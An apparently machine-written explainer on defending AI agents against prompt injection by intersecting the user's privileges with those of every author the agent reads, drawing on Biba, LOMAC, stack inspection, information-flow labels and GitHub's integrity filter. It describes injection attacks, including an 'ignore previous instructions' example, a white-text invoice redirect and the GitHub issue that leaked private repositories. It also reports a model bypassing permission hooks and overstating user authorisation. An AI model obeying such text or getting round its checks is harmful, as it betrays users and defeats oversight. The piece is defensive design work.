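# Limiting an AI agent's authority to that of the least privileged author it has read

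## Why text an agent reads can use the agent's privileges

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next and ordinary software does it. In some agents, the model writes tool calls, which are requests for software outside the model to send a message, open a file or make a payment. The software returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next step. In other agents, the model writes whole programs for the software to run. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes this design as more expressive and harder to control. In both designs, the software turns the model's text into operations on somebody's account.

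In computer security, a principal is a person, group or service that can hold privileges, and a privilege is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as reading Alice's mailbox or paying from a company's bank account. An agent usually works with its user's privileges, but it also reads emails, web pages and documents by other people, most of whom hold far fewer privileges than the user. If one of these authors can get the model to act on what they wrote, they can in effect use the user's privileges.

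One proposal for preventing this is to let the agent take an action only if its user and every author whose text influenced the action could each have taken it on their own. The rule's usefulness depends on whether anyone can determine which authors influenced a language model's action, and on how much legitimate work the rule blocks along with the attacks.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

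In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recounts coining the term prompt injection in September 2022 for an attack that other people had already found. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the wishes of whoever wrote the text instead of the user's. It works because developers join their own instructions and somebody else's text into one string to form the model's input. Willison's simplest example is a translation app that puts "Translate the following into French" in front of whatever the visitor types. If the visitor types an order to ignore the previous instructions and talk like a pirate, there is a good chance the model will obey.

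An attacker can give instructions to an email assistant by sending it an email. Willison imagines a message that tells the assistant to search the inbox for "password reset", forward the results to the attacker and delete the evidence. Researchers at the security company Invariant Labs showed in 2025 that a similar attack works. On the code-hosting site GitHub, they posted an issue (a public comment, often used to report bugs) asking for the project's author to get more recognition and for a list of all the author's other repositories. An agent with access to the owner's private repositories read the issue and published descriptions of them, including one that held plans for a move to South America. The attack worked because the agent was allowed to read those repositories, even though posting a public issue gives no one that right.

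Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, which passes the command and the data to the database separately, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. A language model offers no place to make that separation, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. Developers can mark the untrusted part of the input, or train the model to give priority to the instructions, but these methods add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

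David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a term Norm Hardy coined in 1988. A deputy is a program that holds privileges and acts on requests from others. It is confused when a requester with fewer privileges gets it to use its privileges on their behalf. In a conventional program this is a bug, and a programmer can fix it by making the program check the right person's privileges at the right point. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and has no equivalent fix, so designers should assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools and put firm limits on those tools with ordinary code.

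A system that only predicts tokens can still learn to treat an email differently from its user's request, and models have learned to do this fairly well. But they aren't guaranteed to do it, and how much that matters is partly an empirical question.

### How often attacks succeed on current models

On published tests, models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an outside testing firm. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection, where the attack arrives inside material that the agent reads. For coding agents, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5,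 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

Coding may be easier to defend than other settings. VentureBeat reported a more detailed breakdown from the February 2026 system card for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

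Given those numbers, some of the scenarios must have resisted every attempt, because an independent 17.8% chance each time would have made success almost certain within thirty tries. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't help much in an inbox, where an attacker can retry by sending another email and the relevant figure is the one for many attempts. The same applies to the 0.41% figure for coding. If that is the chance per attempt, and attempts were independent, 200 of them would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. They probably aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 0.41%.

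Later Claude models may do much better on graphical interfaces than Opus 4.6 did, but Anthropic's models are not the only ones with a gap between easy and hard settings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came directly through the chat and higher ones when they came through tools and external content, which is the route an outside author would use.

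Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in application security because attackers keep trying until they find the 1%. If protections against SQL injection had worked only 99% of the time, he says, attackers would have emptied everyone's bank account decades ago. This standard seems right for an agent that can move money, but less obviously right for one that can only reschedule a meeting. An attack's success rate measures how often it works, not how much damage it does. Limiting the agent's privileges reduces the damage without requiring a better model.

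The limit has to be one the model can't bypass. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases of the model working around broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases of it starting subagents with the permission checks off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But if a model can bypass a limit to help a user, an attacker's text might get it to do the same. Zhou and colleagues give a small example of a limit outside the model's control. Their AI calculator answers a question by writing a program, and a type checker, which is conventional software, accepts only programs that return a whole number and touch nothing else. If a visitor asks the calculator to delete all the files on the server and then compute the factorial of 5, the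 model may write the deletion into its program, but the type checker rejects the program before it runs.

Choosing a policy for a calculator is easy because a calculator needs no privileges. The choice is harder for an office agent, which needs quite a few privileges at different times, and someone has to decide which ones it keeps after reading a stranger's email.

### The rule, as people put it in 2025

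In August 2025, in a thread about Willison's talk on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a commenter argued that if an outside party controls even part of a field that a model may read, one must assume that the party controls the agent unless one can prove otherwise. The commenter concluded that the agent should keep only the privileges that the party also holds. After reading emails from two people, for example, the agent may do only what both of them may do. Willison agreed with the premise in a reply.

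A shorter version came out of an exchange on the social network X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the ...". David C quoted this on the NCSC's blog on 8 December 2025, called it attractively simple, and concluded that a model processing a random outsider's email should not have access to privileged tools, because nobody would give that outsider such access.

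The two versions are not quite the same. Taken literally, the short one would hand Alice's agent an administrator's privileges as soon as it read an email from the administrator. Clearly nobody meant that, and the word "drops" more or less rules it out, but the longer version avoids the problem by construction. It also covers several authors at once. Write P(x) for the set of privileges that principal x holds, and ∩ for intersection, meaning the items that two sets have in common. If the authors who influenced an action are a₁ to aₙ, the agent's authority bound is

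B = P(user) ∩ P(a₁) ∩ … ∩ P(aₙ)

With no outside authors, B is just the user's own privileges. Each further author can shrink the set or leave it alone, and never enlarges it. The order in which the agent reads them makes no difference to where it ends up, and a single author with no privileges reduces the bound to nothing. That last case is close to a principle Willison quotes with approval from the paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action. The authority bound is a graded form of the same idea, in which a colleague's email costs the agent less than a stranger's. (Security engineers were intersecting privileges long before there were language models to apply it to.)

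If the attacker is one of the authors in the formula, the attacker already holds every privilege in B, so the injected text can't make the agent perform any kind of operation that the attacker couldn't have performed directly. This holds no matter how susceptible the model is to injection, which is why the rule appeals to people who have given up on making models immune to it.

The rule depends on the list of authors being complete and on the check covering everything the agent can do. The second condition is easy to get wrong. Willison describes an attack in which the model writes a link to an image, with private data encoded in the web address. When the user's screen loads the image, the data goes to the server, without the model ever making a suspicious tool call. Willison has collected fourteen examples of such leaks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. Under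 the rule, displaying that image has to count as sending a message to whoever runs the server.

The argument also has a gap, because it considers kinds of operation but not their contents. An outsider who may file a support ticket cannot file one that quotes Alice's private mail, but an agent that has already read the mail can. Intersecting privileges limits what the agent does next, but it doesn't remove what the agent has already read from the model's context.

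### Alice, Bob and the supplier

Suppose Alice works at a company and has an agent that acts with her privileges. Bob is a more junior colleague. The supplier is an outside firm whose only permission in the company's systems is to file a ticket. The last two columns of the table give the bound on the agent's authority after it has read an email from Bob or the supplier.

| Privilege | Alice | Bob | Supplier | Agent after Bob's email | Agent after the supplier's email |
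|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Alice's mail | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Read the calendar | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Send internal mail | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Send external mail | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Pay up to $5,000 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| File a ticket | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The agent loses only some of its usefulness when it reads Bob's email. If he asks for a meeting, the agent can still check the calendar and reply. But if his message tells it to forward Alice's correspondence to an outside address, it no longer has the privilege to do so.

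Suppose Alice asks the agent to pay the invoice that the supplier has emailed, provided it matches the order, but someone has got into the supplier's mailbox and added a line in white text telling the agent to send $4,900 to a different account. Without the rule, this may well work, because Alice is entitled to make payments of that size and the request comes from her agent. With the rule, the agent's bound falls to P(Alice) ∩ P(supplier) when it reads the email. That set contains only the permission to file a ticket, so the agent can't make the payment even if the model is fooled.

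The bound also blocks the payment Alice wanted. It depends on who wrote the email, not on what the email contains, so a genuine invoice that matches the order exactly restricts the agent as much as a forged one. The agent may also be unable to compare the invoice with the order. If the order is in Alice's mailbox and the agent opens the invoice first, it no longer has the privilege to look for the order.

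The supplier example is typical. People deal with suppliers, customers and applicants largely because each side can do things the other can't, so a rule that allows only what both can do will tend to block the step the dealing was for. The August commenter saw this problem and proposed having a separate agent read the outsider's text and pass on only a tightly structured request. The invoice also raises a more basic doubt about the rule. Alice decided that the agent should pay, and the supplier contributed an amount and an account number, so it is not obvious that the supplier's inability to spend the company's money should determine whether Alice's agent may.

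## Deciding whose privileges limit an action

The authority bound counts the user and every author whose text influenced the action. A designer could instead count fewer people or keep the text away from the agent. Between 1977 and 2007, researchers on operating systems and programming languages studied most of these options for programs and files, and learned what each rule lets through and what it blocks by mistake.

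### Refusing the text, or reading it and losing privileges

The earliest of these rules are in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for a US Air Force project. The Air Force already had rules to stop secrets from leaking, and Biba wanted rules to stop sabotage, in which someone with little standing corrupts important data or programs. In Biba's model, every program and file has an integrity level. A program's level depends on how much the government trusts the person running it, and a file's level depends on how much damage a malicious change could do. Biba's three main policies all forbid a program from writing to a file above its own level, but they differ in what happens when a program reads something below its level.

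Under the strict integrity policy, a program may not read data with a lower integrity level than its own. Alice's agent would therefore never see the supplier's email. (GitHub has a similar filter, which can hide outsiders' text from an agent.) When a read is refused, the program keeps its level and can continue with other work. But the policy blocks a great deal of material, and an agent that can't read strangers' email isn't much use for handling invoices.

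The low-water-mark policy lets the program read anything, but its level falls to that of the lowest thing it has read:

new level = min(old level, level of the file)

MITRE's report proves that this prevents sabotage through intermediaries. Suppose information passes from file to file through a chain of programs. After each program reads a file, its level is no higher than that file's, and it can write only to files at or below its own level. The level never rises along the chain, so the last file can't have a higher level than the first. Replacing levels with sets of privileges and the minimum with intersection turns this rule into the authority bound, applied to everything the agent has read.

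Biba thought the low-water mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. A program could lose write access to files it needed to change, and the only remedy was to restart it. Researchers at Stony Brook University call this self-revocation. They consider the policy strictly more usable than refusing to read, because it permits every safe operation, but programs then fail in ways they weren't written to handle.

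Biba's ring policy is the most permissive. A program may read anything and keep its level, but it is responsible for checking what it reads. An agent that keeps all of Alice's privileges whatever it reads is in effect following this policy, and it relies on the model's ability to recognise an injection.

Fraser (2001) describes LOMAC, a Linux add-on that enforces the low-water-mark rule with just two levels. The system's own programs and configuration files are high, while users' files and everything that arrives over the network are low. When a high-level process (a running program) reads something low, it drops permanently to the low level and can no longer change high-level files, even if it runs as root, the account that can normally do anything. LOMAC can't distinguish a program that has read dangerous data and is working properly from one that the data has taken over, so it treats both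 as compromised.

This interfered with some ordinary work. When a computer joins a network, a small program takes settings from a remote server and writes them into a configuration file, which is the kind of write LOMAC is meant to prevent. The system log has the same problem because it collects messages from low-level programs in a high-level file. Remote administrators have it too, since all their commands arrive over the network. Fraser had to exempt a short list of trusted programs from demotion, and accepted that LOMAC would not contain an attacker who took over one of them while it ran at the high level.

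With those exemptions, LOMAC caused users little trouble. In January 2001 Fraser reinstalled it on the workstation of the chief scientist at NAI Labs and forgot to tell anyone. The scientist, who was using the machine only lightly, noticed nothing for eleven days, until Fraser mentioned it. One light user is weak evidence, and LOMAC may have gone unnoticed because ordinary users' programs ran at the low level anyway and had few privileges to lose. An office agent starts with important privileges and needs them for much of its work, so the same rule would probably be much more noticeable. An earlier version of LOMAC with three levels was more awkward to use, because users had to run separate text editors for files at different levels.

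### Counting callers, history or influence

Many programs combine code from several sources, such as an application and a plug-in, and the computer's owner may not trust them all equally. Abadi and Fournet point out in *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003) that a system can give a piece of code the privileges of whoever runs it, those of its author, or a combination of the two.

Java and Microsoft's .NET used a method called stack inspection to decide whose privileges limit an action. While a program runs, the system keeps a stack of the functions that have started but not yet finished. Before a sensitive operation, such as deleting a file, the system checks that all the code on the stack has the necessary privilege. This handles the usual confused deputy problem. If an untrusted plug-in calls a trusted library to delete a file, the plug-in is still on the stack and lacks the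 privilege, so the deletion fails.

Stack inspection doesn't protect trusted code that calls untrusted code and uses the result. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, in *Beyond Stack Inspection* (2007), illustrate this with a main program that may write to any file and a helper that has no privileges. The main program calls the helper to get a file name. The helper returns "passwords.txt" and comes off the stack. The main program then opens that file for writing, which overwrites it. The stack now holds only the main program and Java's own system code, both of which may write to the password file, so the check passes even though the unprivileged helper determined which file to overwrite.

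Abadi and Fournet's solution is to count all the code that has run. The system keeps the current privileges in a variable, D. Whenever a piece of code with privileges S runs, the system updates the variable:

D ← D ∩ S

D stays reduced after the code returns. In the file-name example, D becomes empty as soon as the helper runs, so the main program can no longer open the password file. This is the low-water mark from Biba's model, but triggered by running someone's code instead of reading a low-level file.

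The history rule also blocks harmless programs. In another example from Pistoia and colleagues, the main program calls a helper that only displays "The program has started", then opens the password file for writing, using a name that the main program's author wrote. The helper did not influence the choice of file, but because it ran first, D is empty and the operation fails. If the programmer swaps the two steps, the program works. Testing can easily miss a failure like this, because it appears only when the parts run in a particular order.

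Pistoia and colleagues propose information-based access control, in which only the privileges of code that influenced an operation limit it. This rule correctly blocks the file-name program and allows the start-message program. But to apply it, the system has to determine which code influenced each operation.

### How labels record influence

In information-based access control, every value carries a label, which is a set of privileges. A value that a programmer writes directly into the code gets the privileges of that code. When the program combines two values with labels R1 and R2, for example by adding two numbers, the label of the result is

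R1 ∩ R2

Before an operation that requires a set of privileges R, the system inspects the stack as usual and then looks at the label L of each value that the operation uses. The operation can go ahead only if R ⊆ L, meaning that L includes every privilege in R. (The implementation section of the Pistoia paper prints this test backwards, as L ⊆ R. A builder who copied that version would let in values from code with no privileges at all, because the empty set is a subset of every set.)

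In the file-name example, the string "passwords.txt" comes from the helper, so its label is the empty set. The label stays empty when the main program stores the string in its own variable, because intersecting any set with the empty set gives the empty set. Opening the file requires the privilege to write to it, which the label doesn't include, so the system refuses. In the start-message example, the file name comes from the main program and carries that program's label, which includes the privilege.

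Labels on values are not enough, because code can also exert influence through a choice. Suppose an untrusted helper supplies a true-or-false value c, and the main program pays account X if c is true and account Y if it is false. The main program's author wrote both account numbers, so both have trusted labels, but the helper decides who gets the money. To catch this, the system also puts a label on the program counter, which keeps track of the instruction that comes next. When the program branches on c, the system intersects the program counter's label with the label of c. A value assigned inside the branch then gets the label

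(label of the program counter) ∩ (privileges of the code making the assignment) ∩ (label of the value)

The chosen account number therefore loses every privilege that the helper lacks. When the two branches rejoin, the program counter gets its old label back.

A branch that the program skips can matter too. If the program replaces the account number only when c is true, and c is false, the old number remains because of c. The system has to reduce the label on that number as well, even though the number hasn't changed. To do this, it needs a list of all the variables that the skipped branch would have changed. Software can produce this list by analysing the program in advance, but it may include more variables than necessary.

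With these rules, Pistoia and colleagues prove a form of noninterference, the property that changing one party's input cannot change a protected output. For any set of privileges Q, suppose a program runs twice, from different starting states that agree on every value whose label includes all of Q in both states. If both runs finish, their final states also agree on every value whose label includes all of Q in both. An untrusted helper therefore cannot change a value that passes the check for Q by varying its contribution.

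The condition that both runs finish matters because a failed check stops the program. An untrusted author can therefore prevent an operation from succeeding, but can't change what it does if it succeeds. For example, a supplier who can't redirect Alice's payment might still be able to block it.

This rule has been used much less in practice than stack inspection. Pistoia and colleagues had built only the part that catches untrusted values in code that asserts its own privileges, and Abadi and Fournet had not fully built their history rule into .NET. Abadi and Fournet considered information-flow control, which includes these labels, often too restrictive and impractical for general use, and they described history as a pragmatic approximation to it. Their approximation needs one variable for the whole program, whereas Pistoia and colleagues' method needs a label on every value and an analysis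 of every skipped branch.

### From running code to reading text

Once an email is in the model's input, its text can affect whatever the agent does next. It therefore makes sense to treat the email's author like a code author, even though an agent doesn't run an email the way a computer runs a plug-in.

On this analogy, stack inspection checks only the people whose requests are still open, which in the invoice task means only Alice. The supplier's email came from a tool call that has already finished, just as the file name came from a helper that had already returned, so stack inspection doesn't check the supplier and the forged payment goes through. Any system that checks only whose account the agent is using has the same weakness.

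The history rule limits the agent to the privileges shared by everyone whose text it has read. It stops the forged payment, but it also has the start-message problem. Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarise an outside newsletter and to tell Bob that the meeting is at three. The agent can do both if it sends the message first, but it can't send the message once it has read the newsletter.

The information-based rule would allow the message in either order if the system could establish that the newsletter did not influence it. In the small programming language that Pistoia and colleagues use, every operation has a rule for determining which inputs affect the result. Nobody has an equivalent rule for a language model, which can use any part of its input in choosing each token. The safe option is a conservative merge, which gives the model's output the labels of all its inputs. But then the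 message to Bob carries the newsletter's label, and the information-based rule blocks everything that the history rule blocks. Blocking less would require measuring influence inside the model.

The program counter is an even bigger problem. In a conventional program, its label returns to its earlier value when two branches rejoin, because the same instruction comes next whichever branch the program took. An agent's conversation has no such point, because an email that the model read at step 3 is still in its input at step 30 and can still affect which tool it calls. The label can return to its earlier value only if the software starts a fresh context without the email or takes the decision away from the model. If the model instead writes a whole program before it reads anything untrusted, the later choices are branches in ordinary code, and the software can track them as Pistoia and colleagues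 describe.

Agents also tend to respond to failures. Pistoia and colleagues designed their check so that a program can't detect a failure and take another route, because its choice would reveal something about the labels, and the system wouldn't track that influence. If a blocked payment leads Alice's agent to ask the finance team for help, the supplier's text has influenced that request too, so the request should carry the supplier's label.

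For a model that reads everything into one context, a builder who wants the guarantee ends up with the history rule, even if the design started out more precise. Abadi and Fournet suggest that the system store the history either as the intersection of privileges or as a list of the code's origins, from which it can work out the privileges when needed. The list seems better for an agent, because the system can then tell Alice whose text caused it to refuse a request.

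### Privileges that have no ranking

In most organisations, two people can each hold privileges that the other lacks, and then neither is the least privileged. People still tend to describe the rule as dropping to the privileges of the least privileged author, which is accurate for LOMAC because it has only two levels, one below the other.

Suppose Carol is an outside bookkeeper who may pay up to $5,000 and file tickets, but can't see the calendar or send internal mail. Bob may use the calendar, send internal mail and file tickets, but can't make payments. After Alice's agent has read an email from each of them, its bound is

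P(Alice) ∩ P(Bob) ∩ P(Carol) = {file a ticket}

This is smaller than either Bob's set or Carol's, and it is the same set the agent had left after reading the supplier's email, even though the company trusts Bob and Carol and the supplier is a stranger. But the system can't use only one person's set, because if it used Carol's, an injection in Bob's email could make the agent send a payment.

In Biba's model, a full integrity level consists of a rank, such as secret, and a set of compartments, such as logistics or budget control. Under the low-water-mark rule, a program that reads a secret logistics file and a secret budget file drops to secret with no compartments, and can't then write to either file.

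Designers sometimes want the code that has already run to limit what a program can do next. Abadi and Fournet use this limit to build a Chinese Wall, a rule that keeps competitors' business apart. A program can start with access to code from two competing companies. Each company's code has the privilege to use its own compartment but not its competitor's, so once one company's code has run, the program can no longer run the other's. The programmer doesn't have to write extra code to keep track of the companies.

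Limiting an office agent to the privileges of the least privileged author it has read is usually a nuisance, and it gets worse as more people join a conversation. Suppose each employee independently has a 90% chance of holding a certain privilege. After the agent has read messages from ten employees, the probability that it still has the privilege is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real privileges depend on department and job, so the agent would be more likely to keep the privilege in a thread within one team, and might be less likely to keep it in a thread between departments.

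Personal resources are the extreme case. Only Alice may read her mailbox, so her agent loses that privilege once it reads a message from anyone else. Redefining the privilege as "read your own mailbox", which everyone holds, would not help, because Bob's text could then make the agent search Alice's mail, which Bob has no right to do.

### Acting jointly, acting for someone and quoting someone

Intersection treats everyone who contributed to an action the same, even though Alice asked for the payment and the supplier only provided the details. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1991) presents a notation that distinguishes such roles in networks where a request might come from a user, a machine, or a machine acting for a user.

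In their notation, A ∧ B means A and B acting jointly, as when two people sign the same request. Joint action can add privileges, since a company may let two managers together approve a payment that neither could approve alone. A ∨ B means the group whose only members are A and B. Either of them could be behind a request from this group, so it is safe to grant only what each could have obtained alone. The authority bound likewise treats the agent's action as coming from "Alice or the supplier", because the system can't determine whose instructions the model is following. The "and" in the usual statement of the rule can be misleading. The agent may do only what Alice *and* the supplier could each do, because the request may have come from Alice *or* the supplier.

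The calculus also distinguishes acting for someone from quoting them. "B for A" means that B is acting for A and can show that A delegated the task. B | A, read as "B quoting A", means only that B says A said something. Acting for someone carries at least as much authority as quoting them. In the invoice task, the agent acts for Alice when it makes the payment and quotes the supplier when it reports the account number. Prompt injection causes the agent to confuse the two, so it issues the supplier's demand for $4,900 as a request on Alice's behalf when it should at most have reported it.

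The calculus suggests a way to allow the genuine payment. The owner of a resource can list the combinations of principals that may use it, and a combination can have privileges that one of its members lacks. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a file that a user may run but not read. The file server may let a machine read the file when acting for that user, trusting it to run the file without showing it to anyone. Similarly, Alice's company could accept a payment request from her agent that quotes an approved supplier, up to the value of the order, even though the supplier isn't authorized to make payments. But the company would need to know that the agent was quoting the supplier rather than obeying them, and a model's output doesn't reliably show the difference. Until something outside the model can establish which the agent was doing, the safe reading is "Alice or the supplier".

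Alice can also start the agent with fewer privileges. The notation "A as R" stands for a principal acting in a role with reduced powers, such as a system administrator working as a normal user. Software that receives only the reduced identity can't recover the full one. If Alice's agent runs as "Alice as calendar assistant", it has no payment privilege for anyone to misuse, no matter whose text it reads. This helps when Alice knows in advance what the task will need.

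### Two coarser shortcuts

All of these rules depend on knowing who wrote a piece of text or code and what its author is allowed to do. Two rules of thumb from 2025 require much less information. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. A user can apply this rule by checking the agent's list of tools, without labelling any text.

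The advice is strict in practice. An email tool gives the agent both private data and untrusted content, so adding almost any way to send information out, even loading an image, completes the trifecta. Alice's agent would break the rule before reading anything from a stranger, whereas the authority bound would let it work normally until it did. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that has no private data, reads public comments and can delete a project's files passes the test, but a malicious comment could still make it delete those files.

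Meta's Agents Rule of Two also covers that kind of damage. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task requires all three, the agent should be supervised, such as by a person who approves its actions. Paying the supplier's invoice requires all three, so Alice would have to approve the payment, whereas the authority bound would block it.

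An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. If it reads strangers' comments and can post on the company's public page, a stranger may be able to publish whatever they like in the company's name, even if the agent has no access to anything sensitive. The authority bound would prevent this, because the stranger has no right to post there. Both shortcuts also force a choice between trusting Bob's email like Alice's own words and distrusting it like a stranger's. That is probably acceptable for a user who is connecting tools at home and has no record of anyone's privileges, because it gives them a rule they can apply. A company that already keeps such records can be more exact.

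| Rule | What it guarantees | Typical wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse low-integrity text (strict integrity) | The agent never reads text from below its level | Reading a supplier's genuine invoice |
| Read anything and keep all privileges (ring policy) | Outsiders can't use the agent's tools directly, but injected text still can | None |
| Read anything and drop to its level (low-water mark, LOMAC) | Information can't pass from a low-level source to a higher-level file | Administering a computer remotely |
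| Check callers that are still active (stack inspection) | Everyone with an open request holds the privilege | A trusted library writing to its own log when less privileged code has called it |
| Count everyone so far (execution history) | Everyone whose code has run, or whose text the agent has read, holds the privilege | Telling Bob the meeting time after summarising a newsletter |
| Count only those with influence (information-based access control) | In runs that finish, nobody who lacks the privilege can change the values that the operation uses | Paying a genuine invoice with the supplier's account number; with a conservative merge, also everything that execution history refuses |
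| Avoid the lethal trifecta | Injected text can't steal private data, if one of the three elements is truly absent | An email assistant replying to a colleague |
| Agents Rule of Two | Injected text can't combine sensitive access with outside effects unless someone is supervising | Paying genuine invoices unattended |

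## Finding the author of each piece of text and that author's privileges

The authority bound is reliable only if its list of authors is accurate. Before an agent reads a piece of text, software has to give the text an integrity label, which records who may have influenced it. Microsoft's *Information flow control*, which describes how to secure agents with deterministic checks, also starts by labelling data. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, such as a list of the people who may read it. Two levels of trust are too few for the authority bound, because the software has to know that Bob wrote an email before it can look up what Bob may do.

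The author's identity should come from a record that the author can't edit. A chat server, for example, records which account posted each message. Email is less reliable, because a sender can type any name into the "From" line. The signatures that mail servers check usually identify the sending organisation, not the person. If an email appears to come from Bob but fails the check, the software should treat it as a stranger's.

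The software then looks up the author's privileges, either those the author holds today or those the author held on the day of writing. Using today's privileges fits the rule's aim of stopping the agent from doing things the author can't do. However, former employees wrote much of any company's archive and now have no privileges, so an agent that opened an old planning document would lose all of its own. Using the privileges from the day of writing avoids this, but it lets a departing employee leave behind instructions that still work.

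The designer also has to decide how much text gets a single label. Suppose a customer writes the description in a support ticket and an employee sets the priority. If the software labels the ticket as a whole, the agent is limited to P(customer) ∩ P(employee), even if it needs only the priority. If each field has its own label, the agent can fetch the priority alone and keep every privilege it shares with the employee. Labeling smaller units never restricts the agent more, because the privileges for a whole document are the intersection of the privileges for its parts. But it helps only if the agent can read one part without the others, because a conservative merge combines the labels of everything in the model's input.

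### Quotations, threads and pasted text

Suppose Bob forwards the supplier's email to Alice and adds a line at the top. The supplier wrote the quoted part and Bob could have altered it, so both count as its authors and it gets P(Bob) ∩ P(supplier). Bob's own line gets P(Bob), if the software can tell where that line ends. Usually the software has only a "Forwarded message" heading or indentation marks to go by, and Bob can type those himself. He could invent a quotation in which Alice tells the agent to make a payment. If the software gave quoted text the privileges of the quoted person alone, the forged quotation would get Alice's privilege to make payments.

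Counting the sender as an author of everything in the message prevents this, because P(Bob) ∩ P(Alice) doesn't include payments. But the supplier can still write something that looks like the end of the quotation, so that the rest of the supplier's text seems to be Bob's. Counting both Bob and the supplier as authors of the whole email is safe. If the mail system has the supplier's original message, it can do better by matching the quoted text against that message.

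Messages in a thread are easier to attribute when the server stores each one separately with the account that sent it. A tool that returns the thread as one block of text loses this information, so an agent that reads it keeps only the privileges that all the participants share. If the tool instead returns separate messages labelled by sender, the agent can read Alice's and Bob's without reading the supplier's. If someone edits another person's message, the label should list both people as authors.

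Pasted text is the hardest case. If Alice copies a paragraph from a web page into her request, the server records only that Alice sent it. The page's author wrote the paragraph and should count as an author too, but an instruction hidden in it gets all of Alice's privileges. Software on her computer could record where copied text came from, though the record would be lost if she saved the paragraph to a file and later opened it in another program. A simpler measure is to give her a separate box for outside material and label its contents as a stranger's. This works only if she uses the box, and it doesn't help with a customer complaint that Bob pasted into an internal document last year, because the server has recorded that text as his.

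### Web pages, search results and tool descriptions

The author of a web page normally has no account at Alice's company, but the software can still assign that author the privileges the company gives everybody, such as viewing its public website. A secure connection shows which site served the page, but not who wrote it, since many sites carry visitors' comments and advertisements. A company could reasonably trust its own documentation site more than others if outsiders can't post there.

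Search results combine extracts from many authors. This makes little difference on the open web, where nearly all authors are strangers, but it matters more in Alice's mailbox. A search for "invoice" may return a line from a stranger's email next to one from Bob's, so the agent can lose most of its privileges after a single query, before it opens any email. Labelling each result separately lets the software withhold the stranger's line from the agent. Outsiders can also affect which results appear, for example by filling an email with likely search terms, and the labels don't record that influence.

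The model also reads a description of every tool it can use, usually written by the tool's developer. If the developer is an outside firm with no privileges at the company, the rule, applied strictly, leaves the agent with no privileges before Alice types anything. In practice, an administrator has to review the description and vouch for it. The software should then load exactly the version the administrator reviewed, because an update could add new instructions. The tool's output needs separate labels because it can contain text that neither the developer nor the administrator wrote, such as meeting titles that other people typed into a calendar.

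### GitHub's five integrity levels

GitHub faces many of these problems in its Agentic Workflows, in which agents do chores for a software project, such as sorting bug reports. Anyone can post an issue on a public project. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes an attack in which a stranger's issue led such an agent to publish private data. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes GitHub's filter for untrusted text, which assigns one of five levels to each issue, comment, code change and pull request (a proposed code change).

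| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| merged | Pull requests that the project has accepted, and all changes in its main line of code, whoever wrote them |
| approved | Text by the project's owners, members of its organisation and invited collaborators; pull requests on public projects that don't come from a separate copy of the code; everything in a private repository; trusted bots and users |
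| unapproved | Text by people who have contributed before or are making their first contribution to the project |
| none | Text by newcomers to GitHub and people with no connection to the project |
| blocked | Text by accounts on the project's block list |

The level depends on both the author and what the project's maintainers have done with the text. A stranger's code reaches the highest level once a maintainer merges it, because merging it means accepting it.

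Whoever sets up a workflow chooses a minimum level, and the agent sees only items at or above it. GitHub Next suggests `merged` for agents that review or restructure code, `approved` for agents that update documentation, and `unapproved` for agents that sort incoming issues. The `none` level is for jobs such as spam detection, and GitHub warns on its reference page against applying such a workflow's output without review. Public repositories default to `approved`, and private ones have no filter unless someone configures it.

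These levels are a rough substitute for looking up privileges. An organisation member's comments are approved even in a repository that the member has no right to change. A stranger can reach the unapproved level by getting a harmless spelling correction merged. Everything in a private repository is approved, including a customer's complaint that an employee has pasted into it.

### How GitHub works out an item's level

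GitHub Next gives the calculation in six steps:

1. The author's relationship to the project sets the starting level.
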